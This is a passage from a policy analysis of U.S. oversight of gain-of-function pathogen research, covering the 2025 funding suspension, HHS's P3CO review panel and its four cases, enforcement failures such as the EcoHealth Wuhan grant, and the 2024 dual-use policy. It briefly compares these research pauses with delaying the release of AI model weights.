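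NIH officials disagreed about who should apply the definition. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged safe. Memoli overruled them and ordered a temporary pause on the full list. NIH defended him in a statement that OncoDaily reprinted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, saying staff had "inappropriately" made the assessment themselves. According to Treatment Action Group, which cited *The Washington Post*, the projects he put back on the list included nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

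A reasonable argument for Memoli's approach is that an institute that funds research has an interest in clearing it. But the staff's review was the step most likely to release harmless projects quickly. The American Society for Microbiology led a letter objecting that the suspended work already received close scrutiny and that stopping it would slow the development of treatments and diagnostics.

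The replacement policy came out in July 2026, but the suspension continued. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said projects would stay paused until agencies had issued guidance and the government had set up an independent review body. By then, some researchers had been waiting for about a year.

### Is a defined task and an exit rule enough?

The 2025 suspension had the two features that seem to have made the 2014 pause work, a defined task and a rule for ending it. Officials had to write a new policy, and the suspension would end once they put it into effect. The order set a deadline of 120 days, but the government missed it by more than ten months. The researchers' earlier moratorium, the least formal of the three pauses, produced new guidelines in about a year.

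The scope of the pause and how officials applied it seem to matter more. In 2014 they named three groups of viruses, reviewed projects individually and granted exemptions within weeks. They also commissioned a study of the disputed research and let its critics respond in public. In 2025 they used a definition that covered far more than likely pandemic pathogens, and suspended projects before deciding whether each one met it.

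Both federal pauses also had a weak exit rule, because they ended only when the government finished its own work. Officials lost nothing by being late, while researchers went without money. A pause that expired on a fixed date unless officials publicly justified an extension would give them a reason to hurry, but it might also let dangerous work resume before they had finished assessing it. A funding agency could then cut off the money again, but officials could not undo the release of a model's weights.

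### What could a pause on releasing weights buy?

A developer that postpones a release can still publish the weights later. It could use the time to test for specific dangers, or to set up managed access before a reviewer asks for it. The developer would probably lose less from the delay than virologists lost from the 2014 pause, because it could keep selling access to the model running on its own computers. Hospitals and independent researchers that need the weights themselves would lose more.

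Delaying the release of a model's weights achieves less when other developers can release similar models. In 2014 one government funded all 18 projects on NIH's list, so a single decision could apply to all of them. Open-weight developers don't share a funder, and a pause in one country does not bind companies elsewhere. Once another company publishes a model with the same dangerous abilities, withholding the first model protects people only if its weights would make misuse easier or more effective than it already is.

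Pausing a release therefore helps most when the model is much more capable than anything people can already download. Even a few months could help if the developer used them to warn the people most at risk, for example by telling software companies about flaws the model can find so they can fix them before attackers have the weights. Without such work, a temporary pause only postpones the harm.

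## How did case-by-case review work, and what could outsiders see of it?

In December 2017, a procedure that became known as P3CO (potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight) review replaced the funding pause. By the end of 2024, an HHS panel had used it to review four projects. Two went ahead with changes, and HHS did not fund the research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (ePPP) in the other two.

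Outsiders know these results but very little about how the panel reached them. HHS has not published its members' names or its reasoning.

### From proposal to award

A proposal first had to pass ordinary review by experts for scientific merit. If the funding agency was still interested, its staff had to decide whether they reasonably anticipated that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP). HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) excluded surveillance and vaccine production, even when the work changed a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence.

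The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in such research, made most of these decisions. A program officer flagged possible cases, and an internal committee decided which ones to refer. According to GAO, researchers whose work needed review could go to the departmental panel, change or remove the relevant experiments, or submit a new proposal. The panel could not review a project unless the funding agency had referred it.

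The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS agency that prepares for health emergencies, ran the panel, which received an analysis of the project's risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. HHS wanted the panel's members to cover ten fields, including biosafety, law, ethics and the development of drugs and vaccines. OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), the White House document on which HHS based its procedure, encouraged agencies to keep such reviews separate from the officials who wanted to fund the work. ASPR was separate from NIH, although both belonged to HHS.

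The panel could recommend funding a project, funding it with conditions, or rejecting it. The panel was supposed to call a project unacceptable if it failed any of eight criteria. But its advice did not bind NIAID. HHS officials told GAO that, according to the National Security Council, only the funding agency had the authority to award money and attach conditions. NIAID therefore made the final decision, wrote any conditions into the award, and checked that the researchers met them.

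### The eight criteria

| Criterion | What the panel had to find |
|---|---|
| Scientific merit | Independent experts have found the research sound. |
| Credible threat | The pathogen could plausibly cause a future human pandemic. |
| Justified risk | The risks are justified when set against the possible benefits to society. |
| No safer alternative | No practical, less risky method would answer the same question equally well. |
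| Capable laboratory | The researchers and their institution can work safely and respond quickly to accidents or security breaches. |
| Responsible communication | The researchers will share their results lawfully, under any conditions of the award, and so that others can benefit. |
| Suitable funding | The type of award lets officials manage the risks throughout the project. |
| Ethics | The research is ethically justifiable, taking into account values such as avoiding harm, justice and scientific freedom. |

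The credible-threat test admits only pathogens dangerous enough to cause a pandemic. A reasonable reading is that this requirement, though it can seem backward, is meant to ensure there is a reason to take the risk. Making a dangerous virus does little to help people prepare if nothing like it could ever threaten them.

HHS did not say how to compare risks with benefits or how large the benefits had to be, and the panel could not take agreed figures from Gryphon's study. Two careful panels could therefore have reached different answers on the same proposal.

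HHS officials told GAO that the panel judged whether a laboratory was capable by looking at how well its institution had followed safety and security rules in the past. But safety practices vary widely among institutions, and a biosafety specialist complained at a public session in 2022 that outsiders could not tell how the panel judged them.

The White House guidance let agencies settle in advance where, when and how widely researchers would share their results. If that did not reduce the risk enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the project or withdraw its funding.

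Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wrote in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* that HHS never defined responsible communication. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, has long criticized experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous. They pointed out that HHS could check the laboratory that first did an experiment, but not every laboratory that might repeat it after reading the paper. Scientists normally share their materials after publication, but Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted the default for ePPP research to be not sharing them.

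### What counts as a safer alternative?

The panel had to find that there were "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question". This test could do more than the others to make research safer, because it concerned whether anyone needed to create the pathogen at all. The wording also favored applicants. A method that was much safer but slightly less informative would not be "equally efficacious", so the riskier experiment could still pass the test. The panel would have to reject it on other grounds, most likely that the extra knowledge did not justify the extra risk.

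A lot also depended on how "the same question" was defined, and an applicant who framed it narrowly could make the dangerous experiment look indispensable. For example, making a bird flu virus that spreads through the air among mammals may be the only direct way to learn which mutations would let it do so. But other kinds of data may be better for deciding which wild strains should worry health officials most, as Gryphon found.

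HHS reports that the panel found no suitable alternative to either project it approved, but does not say which alternatives it considered. NSABB later proposed tougher rules for deciding whether safer approaches, such as computer simulation, could answer the same scientific questions, according to the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*.

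A reviewer would face the same difficulty in asking whether managed access could replace releasing a model's weights. Managed access might serve most researchers almost as well, but not the hospitals that need the weights themselves.

### The four projects

HHS's *Research Reviews* gives the department's own account of all four cases.

| Project | Referred | Panel's finding, according to HHS | Outcome |
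|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicking evolution to define mechanisms of airborne transmission of H7N9 viruses | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released funds in 2019; its support has since ended. |
| Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released funds in 2019; its support ended in August 2020. |
| Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | 2019 | ePPP parts not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the other parts, until March 2021. |
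| Not disclosed | 2024 | ePPP parts not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded none of it. |

Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, ran the project on the transmissibility of bird flu in mammals. It passed peer review in 2013 and received an award. When the pause began the next year, the money went to other research within the same award. In 2018 NIAID referred the project to the panel, which recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. NIAID made those changes conditions of the award and released the funds in 2019. The funding ended in August 2020, so the disputed experiments had federal money for less than two years after a wait of more than four years.

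Cushman (2019), in *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study*, reported that one new condition required Kawaoka's laboratory to tell NIH immediately if it identified mutations that made bird flu contagious in mammals. Officials could then change the next experiment or work out how to share the findings before anyone wrote a paper. NSABB did not have such early notice in 2011.

Early notice doesn't make an accident less likely, though. The laboratory relied largely on precautions from before the pause to reduce that risk. Rebecca Moritz, who oversaw the university's work with dangerous pathogens, told Cushman about a building made for flu research, more than 500 alarm points and FBI background checks on the staff. Lipsitch replied that even some of the world's most secure laboratories had suffered breaches, usually through human error.

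The panel may also have required changes to the experiments. GAO read the award documents for both approved projects and found that the conditions matched the panel's recommendations, but the only condition it cited as an example was extra reporting. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much safer the review made either project.

### Who rejected the third project?

HHS and GAO disagree about what the panel decided in the third case. HHS reports that the panel found the ePPP parts unacceptable as proposed and that NIAID recommended removing them. But in 2023 GAO wrote that the panel had found the project acceptable with additional measures to reduce the risk. NIH then told GAO that it had funded the proposal after a revision replaced the ePPP work with other methods. GAO counted NIH as having adopted the panel's recommendation for only the first two projects.

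Either way, the government funded safer research than the applicants had first proposed. If GAO is right, NIAID was more cautious than the panel that was supposed to check its decisions, but if HHS is right, the panel itself stopped the work. The two accounts could also be loose descriptions of the same advice, since the panel could approve a project on the condition that researchers modify certain experiments. HHS has not published the panel's recommendation, which would settle the matter.

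### Did the review make research safer?

There is a good case that the review changed which experiments were funded. All four projects had already passed scientific peer review, so on HHS's account the panel objected to experiments that other experts had considered worth doing. NIAID did not fund any ePPP work that HHS says the panel rejected, even though it was free to ignore the advice. The third case also shows that a review can remove the dangerous part of a project and leave the rest, since the flu centers kept their other research.

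Case-by-case review may have had a larger effect than the four cases suggest, because NIAID let researchers drop or redesign experiments before a referral. Researchers who expected a long review had a reason to choose a safer method. HHS has not published how often they dropped or redesigned experiments, so this is only a plausible benefit.

Four cases are too few to show whether the panel was consistent. The number may be low because the definition of an ePPP was narrow, and officials at CDC and the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that their agencies had not funded such work. But it would also be low if NIAID had failed to refer projects the panel should have reviewed.

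### How the 2019 approvals came out

The White House guidance asked agencies to be open with the public about funded ePPP projects "to the maximum extent possible". HHS made no announcement when it approved the two bird flu projects. NIH updated its public database of grants, and the journal *Science* reported the approvals in February 2019. At the time, NIH had agreed to fund the Wisconsin work but was still deciding whether to fund Fouchier's in the Netherlands, according to *Studies of deadly flu virus once banned are set to resume*, a news report reprinted by Pulse Uganda.

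Inglesby and Lipsitch criticized the secrecy in *The Washington Post*. HHS and NIH soon publicized the two projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to UW–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*.

Officials replied that the government had debated this research in public for years. Moritz made the same point and noted that Lipsitch had contributed. This is a fair defense of how the government made the policy, but it doesn't address the complaint about the two approvals. The public meetings covered which kinds of research needed review and what principles should apply. They gave nobody outside the government a chance to question the risk assessment for a particular experiment in Wisconsin.

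Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted HHS to publish that assessment, including any dissenting views, before releasing funds. They also wanted state or local health authorities to approve each project, because an outbreak would probably reach the laboratory's neighbors first. Finally, they wanted the NIH director or the health secretary to sign each approval. NIH already required its director's signature for some experiments that make microbes drug-resistant, but outsiders could not tell how senior an official had approved the flu projects.

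NSABB met in January 2020 to discuss how much the government should disclose, but COVID-19 disrupted its work for two years. By 2022 some virologists were complaining too. Angela Rasmussen of the University of Saskatchewan told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that the review process was "kind of a black box" that made things very difficult for researchers.

### Who was on the panel?

HHS listed the fields that the panel should cover but did not publish its members' names or qualifications. GAO therefore could not judge whether the panel had enough technical expertise, one of GAO's five elements of effective oversight. The chair assured GAO that the members were HHS officials with suitable expertise, and CDC confirmed that its staff who regulate dangerous pathogens took part. According to U.S. Right to Know, GAO asked for the names several times but did not get them. The chair eventually gave some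 of the names to a congressional committee in confidence.

A department spokesperson told Cushman that the reviewers were all federal employees and that this allowed HHS to avoid conflicts of interest. Inglesby and Lipsitch thought federal employment could itself be a conflict, since the reviewers might work for the agency funding the research or for a sister agency. They wanted most of the experts to come from universities and nonprofits.

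Each side has identified a real problem. A federal official is less likely than a university virologist to want a grant for similar work, but may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues who support a project. Outsiders could have judged which problem was greater if they had known where the reviewers worked.

### What GAO found in 2026

In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS publish information about the panel's expertise and how it applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not carried out the recommendation.

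In January 2026, GAO published another, wider study of how HHS agencies review pathogen research. It found that their procedures for assessing risk were generally in line with federal biosafety guidance, though it did not test whether the agencies followed them. GAO acknowledged that HHS had published some information about the four P3CO cases, but HHS still did not regularly publish the results of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, or the number of higher-risk projects it supported.

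Officials already collected much of this information. In December 2024, HHS agencies sent the White House a report on their dual-use projects, including the risks they had identified and the measures for reducing them. NIH officials told GAO that their agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by the DURC policies. Officials at ASPR and CDC favored publishing totals, including how many proposals their agencies had turned down because of risk. FDA officials said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to.

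Other overseers were already more open. The Federal Select Agent Program reports each year how many restricted experiments it reviewed, approved and denied. In June 2025 NIH told the institutions it funds to post the minutes of their biosafety committees. It wanted the minutes to show the reasoning behind each decision, including the risk assessment. NIH also began publishing the committees' membership lists. HHS has not published equivalent records for its own panel.

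HHS also neither agreed nor disagreed with the 2026 recommendation. It said it would ensure transparency once the government had replaced its policy on dangerous research.

### How much secrecy does review need?

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full review might tell a malicious reader which experiment the experts feared most and how to carry it out. For an approved project, a short statement of the panel's reasons would add little to that danger, since NIH already posts a description of the research and scientists normally publish the results. HHS could also discuss most of the criteria, such as the laboratory's safety record or the expected benefit to public health, without describing a method.

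Disclosing a rejected project needs more care, because the idea may be new and an official statement that it is too dangerous could draw attention to it. HHS could still name the criteria the project failed without identifying the pathogen or the technique.

HHS officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. These threats are a strong reason not to publish reviewers' names, but the panel can explain a decision without saying who made it. HHS could also describe the members' expertise as a group, though on a small panel detailed qualifications might identify someone. It could let auditors check the names and possible conflicts of interest in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

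HHS gave GAO two further reasons for confidentiality: protecting applicants' intellectual property and letting reviewers speak frankly. NIH keeps ordinary grant reviews confidential for similar reasons. Inglesby and Lipsitch answer that a bad decision in an ordinary review wastes money that could have supported other science, while a bad decision about an ePPP could endanger people who had no part in it. They would let researchers withhold details that might help a competitor, as long as the public could still understand the decision. To protect frank discussion, HHS could publish the panel's collective reasons and any dissent without attributing remarks to individual members.

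HHS cites confidentiality as its reason for keeping unfunded proposals private, and applicants who receive no money have the strongest claim to it. But HHS has already named the flu centers project and disclosed that the panel rejected part of it, without revealing what the rejected experiments were. It could add the reason for that decision in a few sentences. Disclosure could harm the 2024 applicant more, because few laboratories do this kind of work and colleagues might recognize even an anonymous summary. HHS could publish its reasons for several rejected projects together, but that might take a long time, since there were only two such cases in seven years.

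## Why did some risky projects escape review or penalty?

The HHS panel reviewed only four projects in seven years. GAO audited the process in 2023 and concluded that HHS could not be sure the panel saw every qualifying project, because nobody had defined the test for referring a project. Officials also had few ways to punish researchers who broke the conditions of a grant, and even fewer ways to punish laboratories that took no federal money.

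### What counted as "reasonably anticipated"?

Funding agencies had to refer work that they "reasonably anticipated" would involve an ePPP, but HHS did not say how likely that had to be. One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others certain. Under either reading, a program officer who thought an experiment had a 30 percent chance of producing a virus that could start a pandemic would not have to refer it, although most people would want a second opinion at those odds.

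HHS pointed agencies to NSABB's 2016 report for examples, but GAO found that the examples only repeated the definition. HHS and CDC officials agreed that the wording was subjective and said more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough. Yet NIAID had written its own guidance on referrals, and GAO took this as a sign that NIAID staff needed more help than the framework gave them.

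In its guidance, NIAID told staff to err on the side of inclusion. That was sensible, but it was one institute's internal practice, and another agency could have set a higher threshold for inclusion. GAO recommended that HHS and its funding agencies agree on a standard. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open in March 2025.

### The funder as gatekeeper

NIAID decided which of its own proposals the panel would see. The institute knew the science best, but it had an interest in starting the research it had chosen to fund. GAO did not fault this and noted that an internal committee checked the program officers' judgments. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee later called the arrangement an "inherent conflict of interest" in *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024).

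The conflict was greater when NIH's own scientists did the work. NIH had a committee that reviewed dual-use research in its laboratories, but NIH did not require the committee to check proposals for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (ePPPs) until September 2022, almost five years after HHS adopted the framework.

Some work never reached this filter because HHS had excluded surveillance, vaccine development and viruses found in nature. These exclusions kept routine public health work out of a slow process. But they also let a change to a virus escape review because of the laboratory's purpose, which would not make an accident any less dangerous.

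Newly discovered viruses were harder to judge, because scientists who have just found a virus in an animal usually can't tell whether it could spread among people. An agency that took this lack of evidence as a sign of safety could fund changes to the virus without referring the work for review, and might learn of the danger only from the experiment.

### The Boston University coronavirus

In October 2022 Mohsan Saeed and his colleagues at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid coronavirus. They had combined parts of the original COVID-19 virus and the Omicron variant to learn why Omicron caused milder disease. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice infected with it, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all, according to Gillum and Vogel (2022) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

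After alarmed press coverage, the NIH official Emily Erbelding said the university should have discussed the experiment with her agency beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself and that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original virus. Zimmer and Mueller reported that the university's safety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the experiment.

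The paper credited five NIH grants, which complicated the argument about money. In an October 20 letter, Lauer (2022), the NIH official in charge of outside research, asked the university to explain how each grant related to the experiment. NIH told researchers to credit a grant only if the work arose directly from it and fell within its scope.

Waters (2022), the university's vice president for research, replied that Saeed should not have cited three of the five grants. One of the three had helped pay for a system for making variants of the virus, and his team later used that system to make the hybrid. She argued that this did not make the new experiment part of that grant's work. She thought the paper should credit the other two grants for equipment, because the team used instruments bought with them.

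On her reading, a laboratory could build its tools with federal money and then use them for a riskier experiment without telling the agency. This is a poor way to decide which experiments need review, though it may be a reasonable way to account for grants. Even the director of the university's research team acknowledged that the rules were not completely clear, telling the health news site STAT, "It is a murky world," as quoted by Offord in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*.

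The two sides also disagreed about whether the experiment had made a virus more dangerous. The hybrid was less lethal to mice than one of its parents and much more lethal than the other, and HHS had not said which parent to use for comparison. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University suggested comparing a new virus with natural strains. The result in mice was reassuring by that measure, but reviewers would have had to decide before anyone knew the result.

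Syra Madad, an NSABB member, thought the proposal met the criteria for departmental review. The virologist Jesse Bloom thought the risk was not particularly high, because the virus circulating among people had already evolved far beyond both parent strains. Both could be right, since a panel can review an experiment and then approve it.

NIH said it was examining whether its grant rules or the P3CO framework applied to Boston University's COVID-19 experiment, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research*. GAO discussed the experiment three months later but did not say whether HHS should have reviewed it.

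The government had also treated similar experiments differently. A month before the Boston paper, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had published a study of mice they had infected with coronaviruses that carried part of Omicron. CBS News reported that the FDA's internal committees had approved the work and judged that it did not need departmental review. The agency said its scientists wanted to understand the virus, "not identify new ways to make it more potent". Inglesby objected that the rule concerned what an experiment might produce, whatever the researchers intended. NIH had also reviewed proposals for related work at the University of Texas without sending them to the panel, and did not explain why. That work was probably safer, since the researchers generally infected cells instead of animals.

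The Boston case suggests that scientists, university officials and the funding agency could not agree on who had to report what. It is only weak evidence that a very dangerous experiment escaped review. Federal officials did not generally apply the framework to experiments that researchers thought of after receiving a grant. Inglesby pointed out that no one was responsible for checking published papers for experiments that officials had missed.

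### The mpox proposal

Bernard Moss, a virologist at NIAID, told *Science* in 2022 that he planned to combine two strains of mpox, a relative of smallpox that was then causing an international outbreak. He wanted to learn why one strain caused more severe disease than the other. According to the Italian technology site iCrewPlay, a safety panel had exempted the study from special review in 2018 because the mpox virus did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen.

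Republicans in Congress disagreed. Ripon Advance's *McMorris Rodgers questions potentially risky monkeypox research being conducted by NIH* quotes their argument that the experiment could be reasonably anticipated to create an enhanced pathogen. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Fauci's institute hid mpox gain-of-function plans from Congress and the media*, committee staff later estimated that the hybrid might kill 10 to 15 percent of the people it infected and that each patient might infect up to 2.4 others, enough for an outbreak to grow quickly.

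The reported reason for the exemption concerned the existing virus, but the lawmakers were worried about the hybrid. They have the stronger argument under the HHS definition, which covers a pathogen that *results from* enhancement even if its parent could not cause a pandemic. But in their estimates, the lawmakers assumed that the hybrid would keep the worst traits of both strains, which nobody had shown. Even the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*, which reports the committee's charges at length, says the study would not technically have met the regulatory definition.

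The House committee also accused officials of misleading it. HHS told the committee in April 2023 that nobody had formally proposed or planned the experiment. Meeting minutes later showed that NIH's biosafety committee had approved it on June 30, 2015. HHS then maintained that the scientists had never carried it out, according to The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*. The House committee's staff replied that HHS had produced no laboratory notebooks or other records to support this.

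The minutes contradict what HHS first told Congress, but they do not show that the experiment took place. An institute that reviews its own scientists' work needs records that outsiders can check, even for approved experiments that nobody performed.

### Were there few projects to refer?

The small number of referrals does not by itself show that NIAID was hiding work from the panel, because the definition of an ePPP was narrow and NIH officials could reasonably say that few proposals met it. The number of projects involving dangerous pathogens does not show this either, because many of those projects may not make a pathogen more dangerous.

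To find out, auditors would need the proposals that NIAID's program officers flagged, the internal committee's decision on each one and its reasons, and a sample of proposals that nobody flagged. Independent experts could decide which proposals they would have referred, without knowing NIAID's decisions, and auditors could then count how many of those NIAID did not refer.

The sample would have to be large. Suppose the experts checked 300 unreferred proposals chosen at random and found none that should have gone to the panel. They could be about 95 percent confident that the agency had been wrong about fewer than 1 percent of all unreferred proposals. But if there were 2,000 such proposals, 1 percent would be 20, five times as many as the panel ever reviewed. Auditors would learn more from the same effort by concentrating on proposals to alter the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic.

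Such a check would test NIAID's judgment but would miss work that never reached the agency. Finding that work would require comparing published papers with approved proposals and surveying laboratories with other funding.

### EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan grant

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, held an NIH grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. It passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, according to *NIH oversight of EcoHealth grant rapped*. Some of the work there involved making hybrids of SARS-related bat viruses.

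The grant was active during the 2014 funding pause, which covered SARS viruses. An informal NIH committee advised on which projects the pause affected, and NIH decided that the pause did not apply to the Wuhan experiments, according to emails described in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

NIH did not refer the project for departmental review after 2017 either. Its officials told GAO that nobody had shown these bat viruses could infect people, and that they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible in humans. HHS (2022) later added that a virus may attach to human cells in a laboratory without being able to infect a person. This is true, but it shows only that attachment doesn't prove danger. The officials still had to judge how a poorly understood virus might behave after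 researchers changed it.

In the second year of the grant, EcoHealth reported that its partners had made hybrid viruses. NIH then added a condition to the third year's award, requiring EcoHealth to stop work on any hybrid that showed a tenfold increase in growth over its parent strain. NIH officials told GAO that they chose growth as a warning sign because they had no data on how harmful or transmissible the viruses were.

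The limit was a good idea because it replaced an uncertain forecast with something researchers could measure. But NIH relied on EcoHealth to report when a virus had exceeded the limit, and EcoHealth relied on a laboratory in another country.

In experiments in 2018 and 2019, mice infected with one of the hybrids became sicker than mice infected with the parent virus. NIH disclosed this "unexpected result" to Congress in October 2021 and said EcoHealth had failed to report it, according to AllSides' *NIH says grantee failed to report experiment in Wuhan* (2024), a repost of a *Science* article. EcoHealth had also filed the grant's fifth-year progress report nearly two years late.

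NIH also missed the problem. It did not follow up on the progress report until nearly two years after it was due, according to Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023). The finding came from *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards* (2023), an audit in which the department's inspector general blamed both organizations.

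The auditors wrote that NIH concluded, after reading the report, that the research had produced a virus with enhanced growth and that EcoHealth should have told the agency immediately. *Federal Watchdog Slams Fauci's Agency and EcoHealth Over Deal With Wuhan Lab*, an article in the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, quotes these passages and EcoHealth's reply that NIH had never asked for the missing report.

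By then NIH had punished EcoHealth once, for a different reason. It ended the grant in April 2020, soon after President Trump said the COVID-19 virus could have come from the Wuhan laboratory. NIH called this a termination "for convenience", according to EcoHealth Alliance's *Response to the Reinstatement and immediate suspension of 2R01AI110964* (2021). It later reinstated the grant and immediately suspended it. The inspector general found that NIH had given no valid reason for the termination and had not told EcoHealth how to appeal. NIH had not pursued the overdue report, which would have given it a sounder reason to act.

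In August 2022 NIH told Congress that it had ended the Wuhan part of the grant because EcoHealth had not adequately monitored its partners. Yet that year the agency also resumed funding EcoHealth's coronavirus research, with a first payment of $653,392, according to a protest letter from the Office of Senator Joni Ernst (2022). NIH evidently thought stricter supervision could correct EcoHealth's failures.

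On May 1, 2024, *An Evaluation of the Evidence Surrounding EcoHealth Alliance, Inc.'s Research Activities*, a Republican staff report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, set out the case against EcoHealth Alliance. The subcommittee wanted the government to bar EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding and criminally investigate him, according to the House Oversight Committee's *New Select Subcommittee Report Recommends EcoHealth Alliance President Debarred and Criminally Investigated*.

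HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding later that month and began debarment, which makes an organization or person ineligible for federal grants and contracts. In January 2025, more than five years after the experiments, HHS debarred both EcoHealth and Daszak for five years.

None of this establishes where COVID-19 came from. NIH denied that the research it funded had created the virus, and some scientists have published studies that point to a market in Wuhan. Democrats on the House Oversight Committee noted that it is hard to assess whether other work at the Wuhan institute played a role. Wherever the pandemic began, EcoHealth broke its reporting duties and NIH was slow to notice.

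### What could officials do about a breach?

The panel could only advise, so enforcement fell to the funding agency, which could add conditions to a grant, demand reports, or suspend or end the grant. NIH told researchers which safety standards to follow but did not routinely require them to document compliance. It relied on CDC to check whether they followed the rules on listed pathogens.

NIH officials were reluctant to use their strongest penalty. "We want to be cautious about when we use that stick," Jessica Tucker, an official in NIH's science policy office, told The Intercept (2022) about the threat of ending a grant. Caution is reasonable because ending a grant can also stop harmless research and put junior scientists out of work. But if officials consider a penalty too severe for most breaches, researchers have little reason to fear it. Smaller, faster penalties, such as withholding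 the next payment until a late report arrived, might have worked better on EcoHealth.

Gillum and Vogel argue that most of the rules on this research were only guidelines, with no legal liability for breaking them. Universities interpreted the guidelines for themselves, and their safety offices often lacked staff and money. Federal grants did not pay for biosafety staff as part of a research project, so universities had to find the money elsewhere.

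Laboratories without federal funding did not face the penalty of losing it. The P3CO framework covered only research that HHS was considering for funding. White House officials told GAO they had designed it this way because they believed the federal government paid for most ePPP research, but they could not say how much private research there was. The DURC policies covered privately funded projects only if the institution also received federal life-science funding and the project involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins.

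HHS might not even know that a private laboratory existed. In 2009 GAO recommended that one federal body regularly evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories, but the White House rejected the idea. Karmella Haynes, a biomedical engineer on NSABB, told Zimmer and Mueller that a broadly applicable policy would be ideal, but that working out how to enforce it was not part of the board's task.

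### The Federal Select Agent Program

The Federal Select Agent Program legally binds any laboratory that holds a listed pathogen or toxin, whoever funds the work. Virologists and officials who wanted stronger rules for ePPP research often treated it as a model. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, said that recommendations without legal force "will not add up to anything".

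| | P3CO review | Federal Select Agent Program |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | HHS funding policy | Federal statute and regulations |
| What triggers it | The funder expects the work to create, transfer or use an ePPP | A laboratory has or wants a listed pathogen or toxin |
| Private laboratories | Not covered unless they seek HHS money | Covered |
| How officials check | Grant reports | Registration, safety and security plans, and inspections |
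| Main penalty | Loss of funding | Penalties set by law |
| Main gap | Projects that funders do not refer | Pathogens not on the list |

A list is easier to apply than a forecast, because a laboratory either has the pathogen or doesn't. In the mpox case, for example, the more lethal strain was on the list, so the proposed hybrid needed approval under the program even though the 2018 panel had exempted it from P3CO review. Officials revoked that approval in May 2023, during the House inquiry, according to U.S. Right to Know.

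But officials have to recognize a danger before they can list it. In April 2021 someone at a research institution voluntarily told CDC about a plan to combine the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. CDC might not have learned of the plan otherwise. It added such hybrids to the list that November, but the new entry did not cover Boston University's experiment a year later, which combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus.

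Listing a pathogen can also do harm. CDC did not list the COVID-19 virus itself during the pandemic. If it had, hospitals and testing laboratories would have had to report every positive sample, and much of the work on treatments would have been limited to registered laboratories with background-checked staff. The law let CDC exempt, for no more than 60 days, people responding to an emergency, and the pandemic had already lasted more than two years when GAO wrote its report.

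GAO asked CDC to assess this problem and seek new powers if it needed them. In June 2023, CDC asked for authority to exempt a listed pathogen from some or all of the rules during an outbreak. That authority would let it regulate risky experiments on a new pandemic virus while hospitals continued to test for it.

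## What did the rules of 2024 and 2026 change?

When GAO criticized the P3CO process in January 2023, NSABB was finishing its own review of the same rules. HHS had focused on pathogens likely to cause severe disease, but COVID-19 caused a global disaster because it spread easily, even though it killed only a small share of the people it infected. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that the pandemic had strengthened the case for overseeing more kinds of viruses. According to them, NSABB's draft proposed extending review beyond pathogens with high fatality rates. The board also wanted to end the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine research.

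The White House based a new policy on this advice in May 2024. Two years later, another administration replaced it with a ban on funding the most dangerous work.

### The 2024 policy and the order that overtook it

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the DURC policies and the P3CO framework into one system with two categories. Category 1 covered dual use research of concern, and Category 2 covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", a new name for roughly what HHS had called ePPPs. In both categories, reviewers asked whether a project used an agent within the policy's scope, whether it might produce one of the listed outcomes, and how serious the risk was. Research institutions took on much of the work of identifying and managing these projects.

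The new policy also addressed the argument over mpox. A footnote said that Category 2 included any new pathogen with pandemic potential that scientists made from a pathogen without that potential. Officials could no longer exempt an experiment just because the original virus could not cause a pandemic.

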